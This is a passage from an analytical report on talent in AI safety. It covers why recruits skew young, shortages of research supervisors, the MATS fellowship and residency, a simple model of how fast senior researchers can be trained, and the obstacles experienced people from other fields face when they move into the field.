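The figures support Moss on first contact. Suppose that the 8% who first heard of EA through a group all joined before 24, the median age at joining, and would never have joined otherwise. Without them, the median would rise to the age now at the 54th percentile, which is about 25 on a skewed curve that fits the survey's median and mean. So first contact through groups can't be the main reason that people join young. The true effect is probably smaller still, because the 8% includes people who heard of EA through local groups outside universities.

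Counting only how people first heard of EA understates the influence of groups, however. Someone may hear of EA on a podcast but get involved only after joining a group, and 40.5% of highly engaged respondents called a group important. If all of those respondents had joined before 24 and would have stayed away without a group, the median age would rise to between 27 and 29. This assumption is extreme, since many of them also named several other factors. Even then, the movement would recruit mostly people in their twenties.

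Changes over time are also evidence against the student explanation. Between 2015 and 2024, the share of respondents who first heard of EA through a group rose from 3% to about 8%, but Moss says age at first involvement also rose. He gave no yearly figures, and older recruits leaving sooner could partly explain the three-year gap between early and recent joiners.

The movement could stay young even without targeting students. Of the 1,196 answers that the survey team classified, 31% involved active outreach such as advertisements, groups and talks. Another 24% of respondents had found EA material by themselves, and 45% had come across the movement some other way, often through a friend. Friends tend to be close in age, so a young movement that spreads by word of mouth will keep attracting young people. This is an inference, because the survey recorded who the contact was but not their age.

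Moss also mentioned separate surveys of the general public, in which awareness of EA seemed highest among people aged 25 to 44. He warned that the estimates were uncertain because very few respondents had heard of EA. If they are right, plenty of people in mid-career have heard of it, and the main reason so few join is that they don't go on to do so after hearing of it.

AI safety may depend on student groups more than EA does. Chin and Rodskog cite a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, in which university groups were the most common influence on respondents' careers. In the EA Survey, the most common influence was 80,000 Hours. The two surveys covered different people, and the 2023 survey is closer to AI safety. Chin and Rodskog have an interest in showing that groups matter, but that doesn't make the finding wrong.

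### Does the work suit young people?

Some people in the field think a low entry age is reasonable because the work is so new. Kidd argued that employers want experience with the latest tools, such as Claude Code, and that young people are often especially good with them because they have been using them constantly. David Reinstein, a 48-year-old commenter on the forum thread about older people, thought that EA tends to need knowledge of "new stuff" that older people haven't learned, with AI safety as the biggest example.

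A tool's newness by itself only removes an advantage that older people would otherwise have. If a tool is two years old, a 25-year-old and a 50-year-old can each have at most two years' experience with it. For youth to be an advantage, young people must also practice more, learn faster or cost less to hire. Kidd argues that they practice more, which is plausible, but this lead should shrink as more employers adopt the tools. He also expects AI systems to reduce the technical skill that research requires, making the ability to manage people scarcer within a year or two, which would help Judith more than a new graduate.

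However, Kidd also said that MATS fellows with earlier research experience do "so much better on average", and he advised many people to stay in academia and finish a PhD. He gave no figures, and some of the difference could come from the ability that got those fellows into research. His remark is about research experience rather than age, and a 28-year-old finishing a doctorate in machine learning has far more of that experience than most 45-year-old engineers. His evidence therefore supports favoring people in their late twenties over undergraduates, but offers little reason to recruit people who spent their careers outside research.

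The other argument is that committed young people learn quickly enough to be worth training. Kairos used to worry that if very powerful AI arrived soon, students would not be ready in time. It estimated that the most promising people in its programs needed one to three years to have an impact. It now estimates five to nine months, which is why it is expanding its support for university groups. It credits the change mainly to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led some people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs.

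That estimate covers roughly the top tenth of SPAR participants and the top 30% of those in Pathfinder, so it is weak evidence about the typical student. Kairos also seems to judge impact largely by how soon people move into safety work, which is much easier than becoming able to lead it. And if urgency persuades people to leave well-paid jobs, it should speed up older recruits as well as students.

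### Rejected, or never applied?

No public data show whether programs reject older applicants more often or receive few of them, because even MATS doesn't publish its applicants' ages.

Older applicants to MATS could be either less or more likely than younger ones to get a place, depending on their share of applicants. Suppose 15% of fellows are over 35, as a rough estimate from Kidd's figures suggests. If 15% of applicants were also over 35, both groups would have the same chance. If 30% were, an older applicant would be only about 40% as likely as a younger one to get a place, and if 5% were, more than three times as likely.

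Even if MATS accepted older applicants at a lower rate, that would not prove it penalized them for their age, since the formula gives less credit for distant experience at any age. To test for an effect of age itself, MATS would have to compare older and younger applicants with similar research backgrounds. It could probably do this already, because its reviewers read CVs, most of which show when the applicant left university.

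## How a shortage of supervisors limits junior jobs

A newcomer needs a mentor for only a few months in a fellowship, but needs a supervisor for years in a job. Employers in the field say they have too few people who can provide this supervision. The main evidence of the shortage is two rounds of interviews by MATS.

### What employers told MATS

In the winter and spring of 2024, a MATS team held 31 interviews, of 30 minutes to two hours each, with senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders and policy experts. That May, yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues published the results as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. They promised the interviewees anonymity and reported what they took to be the shared view, without saying how many people held it.

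John Teichman conducted the 23 interviews in late 2025, mostly with people who lead teams or hire for them. He also asked about policy jobs, but in fewer interviews. MATS describes the result as a "synthesis of interview impressions, not a quantitative study", which is also true of the 2024 report.

MATS trains junior researchers and depends on donations, which both reports invite. It therefore benefits if funders believe that employers need what it provides, and a fellowship could easily supply some of what the 2025 report recommends, such as standard references from mentors. However, employers expect to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, which is an awkward finding for MATS.

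In the 2024 study, MATS described three types of researcher, though few people fit one type exactly. Connectors, who start new lines of research, often take a long time to produce anything useful because they first have to absorb other people's theories and argue about their own. Iterators, who run experiments, can help a team with a long list of experiments waiting even when they are inexperienced, and an experienced iterator may be able to lead. Amplifiers contribute most by managing people and projects, but they also know enough to do research themselves. In this report's terms, connectors and experienced iterators can be senior researchers, while many amplifiers are research managers.

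| Type | Demand in early 2024 | Demand in late 2025 | What employers expected in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterators | First choice of frontier labs, organizations with fewer than 10 staff and funders of independent research | Still the strongest preference | AI systems will do more of the daily experimental work |
| Connectors | Low, except for people with a strong record | Low | Most technical organizations expect them to become more valuable within two years |
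| Amplifiers | First choice of organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Growing | More demand, especially in governance |

Current demand changed little between the two studies. Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026 that no one was hiring connectors, because the good ones already had jobs or ran organizations. The interviewees' predictions did change. In 2024 they pointed in no consistent direction, but by late 2025 many interviewees expected AI to make new ideas and management more valuable. MATS interviewed a different number of people with a different mix of jobs the second time, so that could explain some of the change. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't formally checked.

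The 2024 team tested the common claim that a lack of research leadership was the field's main constraint, and found it only partly true. The claim applied mostly to mid-sized organizations, and even they often needed people skills more than ideas. Small organizations had plenty of ideas from their founders. By late 2025, MATS was calling the shortage of supervisors a major constraint on technical organizations in general. Both findings could be right, since small organizations start to need managers as they grow to mid-size.

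One reader of the 2024 report objected that asking existing organizations how many connectors they need is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. Hiring managers mostly want people to carry out existing plans, so interviews with them will understate the value of people who might start something new.

### From scarce supervision to scarce jobs

MATS's 2025 interviewees said that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the mentoring gets worse, and that more money does not raise that number. Suppose a funder offers Owen, the invented 29-year-old who leads a team of five, the salaries for three more people. If he hires three graduates, he will have eight people to supervise and perhaps no time for his own research. He would do better to hire one person who needs half an hour of his time each week and leave the other two posts empty.

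Owen then has to predict who will need so little help. MATS's interviewees said that credentials, interviews and even publications were poor guides, and that professors call all their students brilliant. They put far more trust in having worked with a candidate, or in a recommendation from a colleague who had. Fellowships matter so much for hiring because a mentor watches a fellow work for three months. Some employers thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but produce less research.

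MATS's own records support the employers' distrust of paper applications. In three successive cohorts, applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. A coding test predicted who would get in but not how mentors would rate them. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, who were probably more alike than the whole pool, so applications may predict performance somewhat better than these results suggest.

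Referees already matter at the fellowship stage. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organization predicted better than any other type of reference whether a mentor would list an applicant as someone to accept. Mentors listed 4.4% of applicants with a referee from an industry outside AI, compared with 9.2% of those without one. Applicants with such referees probably also had less research experience, so the raw figures don't show how much of the gap the referees caused. Judith, the invented 45-year-old engineer whose career was at a payments company, would be in the group with the lower rate.

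People who finish a fellowship but find no job in the field can work alone on a grant or leave. Those who work alone may get better at experiments, but they get little correction from more experienced researchers and no practice managing others. If enough people end up in this position, the field produces few new supervisors, and the next group of juniors faces the same shortage.

Employers could break this circle by training juniors anyway, but each has a reason to wait for someone else to do it. An employer that spends two years supervising a junior may see that person leave for a better-paid job elsewhere, and much of the benefit then goes to the rest of the field.

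MATS found one exception in some larger, well-established organizations, which had enough capacity to take on more people but couldn't grow because of internal headcount rules. MATS doesn't name these organizations or say how many there were. Another good supervisor would create no junior jobs there unless the headcount rules also changed.

### How many people can one person supervise?

Nobody seems to have measured how the quality of supervision falls as the number of people per supervisor rises. The available figures give only the number of people per supervisor, which varies widely.

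| Setting | People per supervisor |
|---|---|
| MATS, winter 2023–24 | 3.2 (63 fellows, 20 mentors) |
| MATS, winter 2024–25 | 2.0 (77 fellows, 38 mentors) |
| MATS, summer 2026 | 1.2 (about 120 fellows, 100 mentors) |
| Team managers, estimate by yams and colleagues in 2024 | 5 to 10 |
| Managers at OpenAI, according to Kidd | 10 to 20 |
| One manager in alignment science at Anthropic, according to Kidd | 18 |

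The MATS figures are for mentors who spend about an hour a week on each fellow, usually alongside another job. The estimate of five to ten comes from the lead author's reply to a reader who worked on interpretability at Anthropic. The reader said management was the most important role the team was hiring for, and that a lack of managers would probably limit its growth. The lead author agreed that one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, and estimated that the manager accounts for about half of the team's output.

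A lab that gives one manager 18 reports, as Kidd describes, apparently finds this workable, but that may not mean there is enough supervision. Meeting each report for an hour a week would take 18 hours, nearly half of a normal working week, before the manager had read any drafts. People in such a team probably set much of their own direction and learn from each other. That can work if the lab hires only people who need little help, as MATS says employers do. Kidd was also speaking from memory about other people's companies.

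Fast growth pushes labs toward such large teams. Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was growing threefold a year. At that rate, a team of 40 with one manager for every ten people, for example, would have to go from four managers to 12 within a year. Unless the lab recruited managers from outside, about one in five of the 36 people who weren't managers would have to become one. With one manager for every four people, 20 of the 30 non-managers would have to. Kidd said that labs therefore consider whether new hires are good enough to justify the extra management and whether they can soon manage others.

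Organizations can ease the shortage by splitting supervision between people managers and research leads. Google DeepMind does this, and yams and colleagues predicted that Anthropic would lower its requirements for managers if having too few of them held it back badly enough. A people manager can take over career advice and conflicts between colleagues, but a junior researcher still needs someone to explain why an experiment was the wrong one to run.

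### More fellows than places

Based on its author's unpublished research, the review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish AI safety fellowships in 2026. Some of them will do more than one. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which traced more than 600 alumni of various programs, found that 13 had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, and similar numbers between several other pairs of programs.

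Even so, the number of fellows is very large compared with the field, which had 1,100 people in 2025. If the field grew by between 21% and 40% in a year, and 5% of its people left, it would take in roughly 290 to 500 newcomers. There would be between four and nine fellows for every opening, and some openings will go to people who never did a fellowship. The share of MATS alumni who stay in the field, 80%, can't be typical of all programs, because if 80% of this year's fellows stayed, they would outnumber everyone who worked in AI safety in 2025.

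The competition begins with the fellowships, many of which accept fewer than 3% of applicants, according to the review. For summer 2026, MATS had about 100 mentors and 120 places, and 26% of its roughly 2,200 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. MATS is now moving to three fellowships a year, which would mean about 360 fellows a year if each round were as large as that summer's. Most of them will be looking for jobs within a year, but few are likely to be ready to supervise anyone until several years later.

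### How fast can the field make senior researchers?

A simple model shows how supervision limits growth. Suppose that a fraction f of senior researchers supervise juniors, that each of them supervises s people at a time, that a junior takes t years to become senior, and that a share r of juniors stay and do become senior. For every 100 senior researchers there are then 100·f·s juniors in training. About one in t of them finishes each year, and a share r of those join the senior group. So the senior group grows each year by

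growth = r · s · f / t

With r = 0.6, s = 3, f = 0.5 and t = 4, growth is 0.6 × 3 × 0.5 / 4 = 0.225, or 22.5% a year.

That is a little too optimistic, because in a growing group more juniors are in their first year than in their last. If everyone takes exactly four years, 100 senior researchers train 150 juniors in that time, and 90 of them become senior. The group grows from 100 to 190, or 17.4% a year. In general, the group multiplies by 1 + r·s·f every t years. The table changes one input at a time.

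| Input changed | Growth by the simple formula | Growth if everyone takes exactly t years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 17.4% |
| r = 0.3 | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| r = 0.8 | 30% | 21.8% |
| s = 1 | 7.5% | 6.8% |
| s = 6 | 45% | 29.4% |
| s = 10 | 75% | 41.4% |
| f = 0.25 | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| f = 0.8 | 36% | 25.0% |
| t = 2 | 45% | 37.8% |
| t = 6 | 15% | 11.3% |

All four inputs are guesses to some extent, and f is a pure guess, because nobody has published what share of senior researchers supervise anyone. Some evidence supports s = 3, which is near the top of the range for MATS mentors and well below the numbers at the labs. The 80% of MATS alumni still in the field is probably an upper limit for r, because many people stay without leading research. The value of t could be far too high for someone like Neel Nanda, who was leading a team at DeepMind by 26, and too low for most people.

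Supervisors could immediately raise s, the number of people each of them takes on. But if they took on six people instead of three and the share who became senior fell by half as a result, the group would grow no faster than before.

The model also assumes that no senior researchers leave. If 5% of them leave each year, growth in the base case falls from 17.4% to about 13%. Technical safety work has been growing by somewhat over 20% a year and the whole field by perhaps 40%, so if the number of senior researchers grew by 13%, the number of people per senior researcher would keep rising. If the field grew by 40% a year, that ratio would double in a little over three years. The model also leaves out people who arrive from other fields already able to lead research, who would slow this rise.

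In the base case, every 100 senior researchers open roughly 50 supervised junior posts a year, counting those that juniors vacate and those that newly senior people add. If all of the 330 or so people who might have five or more years in the field were senior, which is surely an overestimate, they would open about 170 posts a year, while over 2,000 people may finish a fellowship this year. Employers compete for fellows who can already work without much supervision, because those fellows don't need one of these posts.

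### Is the bar high, or are supervisors few?

Another possible explanation is that most applicants aren't good enough to be hired, however many supervisors there are. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers have the money and the need for more staff but find that "people are not at our bar".

The two explanations overlap, since a shortage of supervisors is a good reason to hire selectively. If supervision is the constraint, doubling the number of supervisors would lead employers to hire people they now turn away, but if ability is the constraint, employers would hire a few more people and leave the other posts empty. Nobody has tried this with jobs, but fellowships offer a partial test.

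MATS does not lack willing mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor and together wanted 223 fellows, while MATS planned to take 80. For the following summer, 115 people applied. According to the review of talent constraints, many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for, which a shortage of places can't easily explain.

Willing mentors may not be good ones, however. MATS asked 12 advisers to rate the 87 and mostly took those with an average of at least seven out of ten. Some of the people it accepted wanted fewer fellows than it offered them, and the cohort ended up at 77. The most highly rated mentors may therefore have been short of time, while others had time to spare. Mentoring someone for three months is also a much smaller commitment than hiring them, so a researcher who supervises one fellow each summer may still have no room for a permanent junior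 colleague.

The evidence about applicants is also mixed. For the summer of 2026, MATS mentors looked at 804 applicants, invited 519 to an interview or a work test and listed 189 they would accept. MATS made 126 offers and put the other 63 on a waiting list. On these numbers, the cohort could have grown by half without lowering the standard if there had been more places. But mentors left 615 of the 804 off their lists, which suggests that many applicants fell short of their standards. That count probably overstates how many did, because a mentor with room for one person has little reason to list five.

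Before that, MATS had cut the pool by about 1,200 people so that mentors could get through it. The cut suggests that reviewers' time was seriously limited, but it probably excluded few good candidates. Among the applicants who reached the mentors, those with the lowest scores were almost never listed, so people with even lower scores would have had little chance.

The success of returning applicants is harder to explain by ability alone. Mentors listed 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. If MATS had been taking everyone who was good enough, the applicants it rejected would have been weaker and should have done worse the next time. However, they may have improved in the meantime, or only the near misses may have reapplied. The anonymous analyst concludes that mentors see little difference between the two groups once both reach them, but on the empirical track mentors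 still listed 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of new ones.

Mentors' opinions of people who did get in also suggest that ability matters. After the winter 2023–24 program, mentors judged that only 41% of the fellows they evaluated could get a job offer from a safety team within a year, even though all of them had come through a selective process. Some mentors may have based this judgment as much on how few jobs there were as on the fellows' skills.

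Supervision probably matters most for research jobs. Several of the 38 organization leaders in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* thought that one to three years of relevant experience plus a course or fellowship could be enough to get hired, except in technical AI research, where MATS finds the shortage. The people they found hardest to recruit were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and Europeans who know the field.

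*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, an April 2026 post by Kairos, argues that one of the field's largest gaps is capable generalists, such as program managers and founders, and that junior people with the right abilities become researchers because the route into research is clearer. The post also announced a Kairos residency for generalists, so Kairos has as much of an interest in its answer as MATS does. The two diagnoses are compatible, though, because a good program manager can take over work that keeps a senior researcher from supervising juniors.

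Few advertised jobs are open to juniors either, but advertisements can't show whether a shortage of supervisors is the cause. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected all 69 open jobs that eight safety organizations were listing on 17 June 2026. About four were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had a senior title such as director or head. Only 11 stated a minimum number of years of experience, and the median minimum was four. The sample is small, includes many jobs outside research and covers only organizations whose listings a program can read. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* also notes a lack of entry-level posts on its job board, and says that employers often want people with decades of experience but may never advertise those jobs. Counting advertisements could therefore understate the demand for senior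 people.

### AI agents and the demand for juniors

AI agents can now write code, run experiments and build whole features on their own, which is much of the work employers used to give juniors. MATS's 2025 interviewees expected that within two to five years they would want fewer people for junior technical work and more people with research judgment who can direct AI systems. Some teams at frontier labs told MATS that the way they work had completely changed in three years.

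The interviewees also thought that coding agents help senior engineers more than junior ones. An experienced engineer notices when an agent's code is poorly designed and sends it back, while a junior may accept it and leave the team with code that somebody has to rewrite. This is plausible, but MATS reports no measurements, and the interviewees were mostly managers, who have some reason to think that experience like their own is hard to replace. The interviews are also nearly a year old, and coding agents change quickly.

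This is compatible with Kidd's expectation that research will need less technical skill and more management. If he and the interviewees are both right, agents make research easier to do but its quality harder to judge. Juniors could then produce far more, but senior researchers would have more to check.

There is little evidence of what employers have actually done. The June 2026 count of job advertisements has no earlier count to compare it with, so it can't show that agents caused the lack of junior posts. Across the American job market, the data company Coresignal found that the entry-level share of all advertisements fell from 34.7% to 30.6% in a year. But companies that build AI advertised a larger share of entry-level office jobs than similar firms, 13.3% compared with 7.8%. Coresignal warns that this is only an association, and it sells the kind of data it was analyzing. Still, AI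 companies don't seem to have stopped recruiting beginners.

In the model, s falls if senior researchers spend their time directing agents instead of juniors, and going from three juniors to one cuts the growth of the senior group from 17.4% to 6.8% a year. Each team might gain right away, but the shortage of senior researchers would appear only when today's juniors should have been ready to lead. Agents could also speed up growth. If they answered routine questions, a supervisor could take on more people, and if they let a junior run in a month the experiments that used to take a year, t might fall. Halving t to two years would raise growth from 17.4% to 37.8%.

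Whether AI agents shorten the time juniors need supervision depends on whether juniors learn from the experiments that agents run for them. According to yams and colleagues, iterators develop judgment by doing many experiments while taking part in the field's debates. A junior who predicts each result and works out why a prediction failed could learn faster with an agent than without one. A junior who only passes the output to a supervisor would learn little and take up as much of the supervisor's time as before.

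## Bringing in experienced people from other fields

AI safety can recruit some of its supervisors from other fields, where many people already know how to run a research group or an organization. The AI Security Institute, for example, hired its interim director from GCHQ and its research director from Oxford. But employers find such people hard to attract, and people with established careers give up a lot to move into AI safety.

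### Commitment or experience

Organizations that hire senior operations staff usually want someone who is both experienced and committed to reducing the risks of AI. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports, from anecdotal evidence, that the market mostly offers committed juniors and experienced people with little commitment, and suggests that the same trade-off applies to most kinds of job. The AI governance grantmaker interviewed for the review described it too.

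Employers have practical reasons to care about commitment. A safety nonprofit has no customers and often no quick measure of success, so a director who cared mainly about growth could steer it toward whatever funders liked, and it might take years for anyone to notice. An uncommitted person is also more likely to leave when a frontier lab offers twice the pay.

But commitment is hard to observe. Employers probably judge it partly by whether a candidate has taken the usual course, read the usual papers and met people in the field. Before her fellowship, Judith, the invented engineer who moved into safety at 44 or 45, might have cared as much as anyone and still have seemed uncommitted in an interview. To the extent that this happens, employers are underestimating how many experienced people would suit them, and they would learn more from a trial of a few months than from an interview.

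Jobs also differ in how much commitment they need. Someone who has supervised doctoral students for fifteen years can explain why an experiment doesn't support its conclusion, whatever they think about the risks of AI. Those beliefs matter much more when deciding which question the team should study. An organization could have an experienced outsider review experiments and let someone like Owen choose the questions, much as Google DeepMind already separates people managers from research leads.

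### What a move costs in mid-career

The review argues that people who run fellowships or advise donors need tacit knowledge that "can't be brought from any other field, or learned through reading groups". Its author had organized an effective altruism community but still needed six months of full-time work on the Astra Fellowship, with a mentor in the San Francisco Bay Area, to learn the job. Most fellowships select for research skills, so an experienced manager is unlikely to get into one. The author thinks personal connections are the most promising way in for such people, but someone who has spent twenty years in payments or hospitals probably has few connections in AI safety.

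The financial cost depends heavily on what a person already earns. MATS will pay its fellows $6,400 a month in winter 2027, or about $17,700 over 12 weeks, and cover their housing, meals and travel. If Judith had been earning $250,000 a year, she would give up about $57,700 in salary over those 12 weeks, so the fellowship would cost her about $40,000 before tax. Each month of job hunting afterwards would cost another $21,000. A doctoral student living on $40,000 a year would nearly double their income during the fellowship.

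Location also makes it harder to recruit experienced people, especially in policy. People who work on American policy usually have to spend a lot of time in Washington, and those who work on European Union policy need to be in Brussels. Mid-career people are more likely to have a working partner and children at school, so they are less likely to be able to move for a post that might last a year. Some government posts also require citizenship, a security clearance or a law degree.

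Newcomers may also lose status. Judith went from managing twelve engineers to carrying out projects that other people designed, possibly under a mentor in his twenties. If the review is right that the field rewards researchers more than it rewards leaders, an experienced executive can't expect to regain that status by running a safety organization.

### Are established researchers harder to persuade?

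Another possible obstacle is that experienced machine learning researchers don't believe the risks are serious. Two sets of data from 2022 give mixed evidence on this.

Vael Gates conducted 97 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with researchers whose median age was about 30. In each interview, Gates presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut down. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) counted researchers as sympathetic only if they thought both arguments were valid.

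The researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower average h-index than those who accepted them. The h-index is the largest number h for which someone has written h papers with at least h citations each. Sympathetic researchers also tended to work at higher-ranked universities. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, was −0.37 among 67 people. It is negative because the best university is ranked number one. Squaring it suggests that university rank accounts for about 14% of the variation.

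The p-value was 0.002, so if there were no real link, a correlation this strong would appear by chance about once in 500 tries. But Gates looked at dozens of graphs and did not correct for the number of comparisons. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by that number, so at the usual threshold of 0.05, the result would remain significant with 25 comparisons but not with 30.

Age made little difference to whether researchers accepted the arguments. If anything, those who rejected them were a couple of years younger. So there is no sign in the interviews that experience makes people less receptive, but only three of the interviewees were full professors, and some interviewees may have held back objections because it is awkward to tell someone that their argument is invalid.

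The second set of data comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that in the 2022 round, researchers with five years' experience or less were more concerned about the risks of advanced AI than those with longer careers. The graphs compare the share of each group that put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5% or more. Gates noted that the gap ran in the same direction on three questions but varied in size. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded Apollo Research, had the same impression after talking to more than 100 academics about AI safety.

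Both findings could be right, because Gates explained the arguments before asking people what they thought of them, while AI Impacts asked for a number without presenting the arguments first. A professor who had never thought much about the subject might give a low number in a survey but accept the argument in conversation. Only 39% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment. In the 2022 survey, people who had thought more about very capable AI were more worried about it, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were the least concerned. Familiarity may not be the cause, though, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

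Gates's interviews and the 2022 survey both took place before ChatGPT came out, and concern has since spread. Later rounds of the survey covered 2,778 people in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 5% to 10% between those two rounds.

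Only one in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 responded, and AI Impacts thinks that staff at frontier companies were probably underrepresented. Portfolio doesn't break down the answers by career length, so it's unclear whether the gap between junior and senior researchers had closed by 2024 or whether juniors account for most of the rise.

Researchers who are persuaded that AI safety matters may also be unwilling to move into the field. In Gates's interviews, researchers with a higher h-index were no more interested in doing alignment research than the others. Gates concluded that the researchers asked about it mostly wondered whether they were free to take on a project close to their existing work, and that they needed to hear about concrete problems of that kind, not general arguments.

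Gates wrote to 86 of the interviewees five or six months later, and 82 replied. About half said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or about 12 people, had done something new at work because of it. Oddly, none of the 12 had said during the interview that they were interested in working on alignment. One new action for every eight conversations is a good result for less than an hour each, but the question was broad enough that reading a few papers could count.

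### Advice, outreach and grants

The review of talent constraints names four organizations that help experienced people move into the field through career advice and events: Successif, High Impact Professionals, Consultants For Impact and Probably Good. It gives no figures on how many of their clients changed jobs. Its author thinks the field has nothing for experienced people on the scale of university groups, which reach many students and give organizers a track record before they apply for jobs.

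Advice is most useful to people who don't know what help exists. An early-2021 survey by AI Safety Support, an organization that helped newcomers, suggests that many newcomers didn't. One of the people who ran the survey recalled that between 20% and 70% of respondents had asked for help that was already available. The range is wide because it came from memory. About half of the respondents were probably viewers of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.

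The survey also found that people in industry were much more interested in jobs, internships and fellowships than academics, who mostly wanted reading lists and project ideas and were less worried about funding. Only 89 people from industry and 31 from academia answered the question about what would help them, but the academics' answers fit what Gates heard a year later.

Several programs try to give academics research problems and contacts. Gates went on to found Arkose to hold similar conversations with experienced researchers, and FAR.AI has run workshops where established machine learning researchers meet people who work on alignment. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project and the philanthropic organization Schmidt Sciences have offered grants that let professors study safety questions without leaving their universities.

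A grant to a professor could increase the number of supervisors quickly, because a professor already runs a research group. If two of her six doctoral students switched to safety topics, she would supervise them for years, and no safety organization would have to. The main danger is that professors will describe their existing work as safety research to win the money. Funders can partly guard against this by asking applicants what they would do differently with the grant.

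### The MATS Residency

In January 2026 Ryan Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS was considering a one- to two-year residency for senior researchers. MATS has since launched it. The first application window opened on 25 August 2026 and closes on 31 October, and the first residents are due to start in early 2027, according to MATS's *Three intake windows. Rolling start dates*. The program therefore won't have results until well into 2027.

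The residency suits people in mid-career much better than the fellowship does. The residency figures come from MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*.

| | MATS Fellowship | MATS Residency |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 12 weeks, with a possible extension | 6 to 24 months |
| Pay | $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel | $155,000 to $285,000 a year, plus benefits |
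| Guidance | A mentor, at least an hour a week | Advisers, with a review about every 12 weeks |
| Places | About 120 in summer 2026 | Up to 30 a year |

MATS also offers up to $25,000 toward relocation, which can cover a partner and children. Residents need to spend only a third of their time at an office in London, Berkeley or Washington. Judith would still take a pay cut from $250,000 unless MATS placed her near the top of the range, but she would have health insurance, a pension plan and up to two years to find her next job.

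The Bridge track, one of three in the residency, is for experienced people moving into AI safety. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* lists their likely obstacles as too little time to learn the field, no visible record of safety work, and few contacts. Residents new to the field begin with an orientation week, and a "placement desk" helps them find jobs and writes referral letters. Professors can use the track for a sabbatical of up to two years, usually full-time. But a professor on leave will probably have less time for her doctoral students, so a sabbatical may add less supervision than a grant that keeps her at her university.

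MATS is less clear about how far outside AI safety it will look. On its website, it invites experts from any field and mentions cybersecurity, epidemiology, diplomacy and liability law. But when it announced Bridge, MATS said the program was not meant for people new to research and assumed a track record that needed "redirecting toward AI safety". A cybersecurity researcher would qualify under both descriptions, but Judith, who had never done research before her fellowship, probably wouldn't qualify under both.

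Some of the places could also go to young people already in the field. The announcement includes recent PhDs who want an alternative to a postdoc, and former MATS fellows who temporarily can't join a frontier lab. All three tracks share the 30 places, so if Bridge got a third of them and half of those went to mid-career people from other fields, the residency would bring in about five such people a year.

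### Importing compared with training

Recruiting from other fields overlaps with training new researchers. Career advisers at 80,000 Hours have argued that the shortage of mentors matters much less for people who enter through ordinary academic or software engineering careers than for those who rely on fellowships, and they recommend trying the ordinary routes first. This is probably because universities and technology companies provide years of close supervision. Someone who finishes a machine learning PhD at 29 and then joins a safety team is also a recruit from another field, although a young one. They have learned how to run experiments from people outside AI safety and mainly need to learn which safety questions matter. The advisers also warn that safety jobs are hard to get even with experience.

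Bringing in experienced people is faster than training junior researchers. A Bridge resident could be ready to lead after 6 to 24 months, compared with perhaps four years for a junior researcher. The difference matters more to people who expect very capable AI soon. In January 2026 Kidd cited forecasts that gave a 20% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2028 and a median date of around 2033. A student who started a fellowship now and took four years would be ready to lead a team in about 2030.

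The earlier model of training also gives a rough idea of how many senior people the field needs to bring in from other fields. In its base case, with 5% of senior researchers leaving each year, the senior group grows by about 13% a year. To keep up with a field growing by 21% a year, it would need to bring in people equal to another 8% of its size each year. With 330 senior researchers, that would be about 26 people a year, or about 90 if the field were growing by 40%. The number of genuinely senior people is probably well below 330, which would lower both figures. The Residency could meet a good part of the lower target if most of its places went to senior people from other fields, but not if only five did.

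A one-year residency at the middle of the pay range costs $220,000. Four years of a junior researcher's salary at $170,000, the rough figure Kidd gave for FAR.AI, comes to $680,000. If 60% of juniors become senior, the field pays about $1.1 million in salaries for each new senior researcher. Residencies would cost that much per senior researcher only if fewer than one resident in five went on to lead safety research. Nobody yet knows the success rate for residents. These estimates leave out computing and relocation, and they count all pay as a training cost even though both groups do useful research while training.

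Bringing in experienced people also takes less of senior researchers' time, the scarcest resource, than training juniors does. Supervising a junior for an hour a week over four years takes about 180 hours, or 300 hours for each junior who becomes senior. A resident who needs detailed advice only every 12 weeks takes a small fraction of that.

The risks of bringing in experienced people from other fields are harder to control than those of training junior researchers. A supervisor can usually stop a junior researcher's bad idea within a few months, but an eminent newcomer may set a team's direction for years before anyone is confident enough to object, and may prefer problems that suit their old skills over those that matter most for safety. Newcomers with weak commitment may also leave once their grant or residency ends. However, people trained in the same few programs by the same mentors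 may share the same blind spots. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the people best placed to start new lines of research are typically already experts in some other area.

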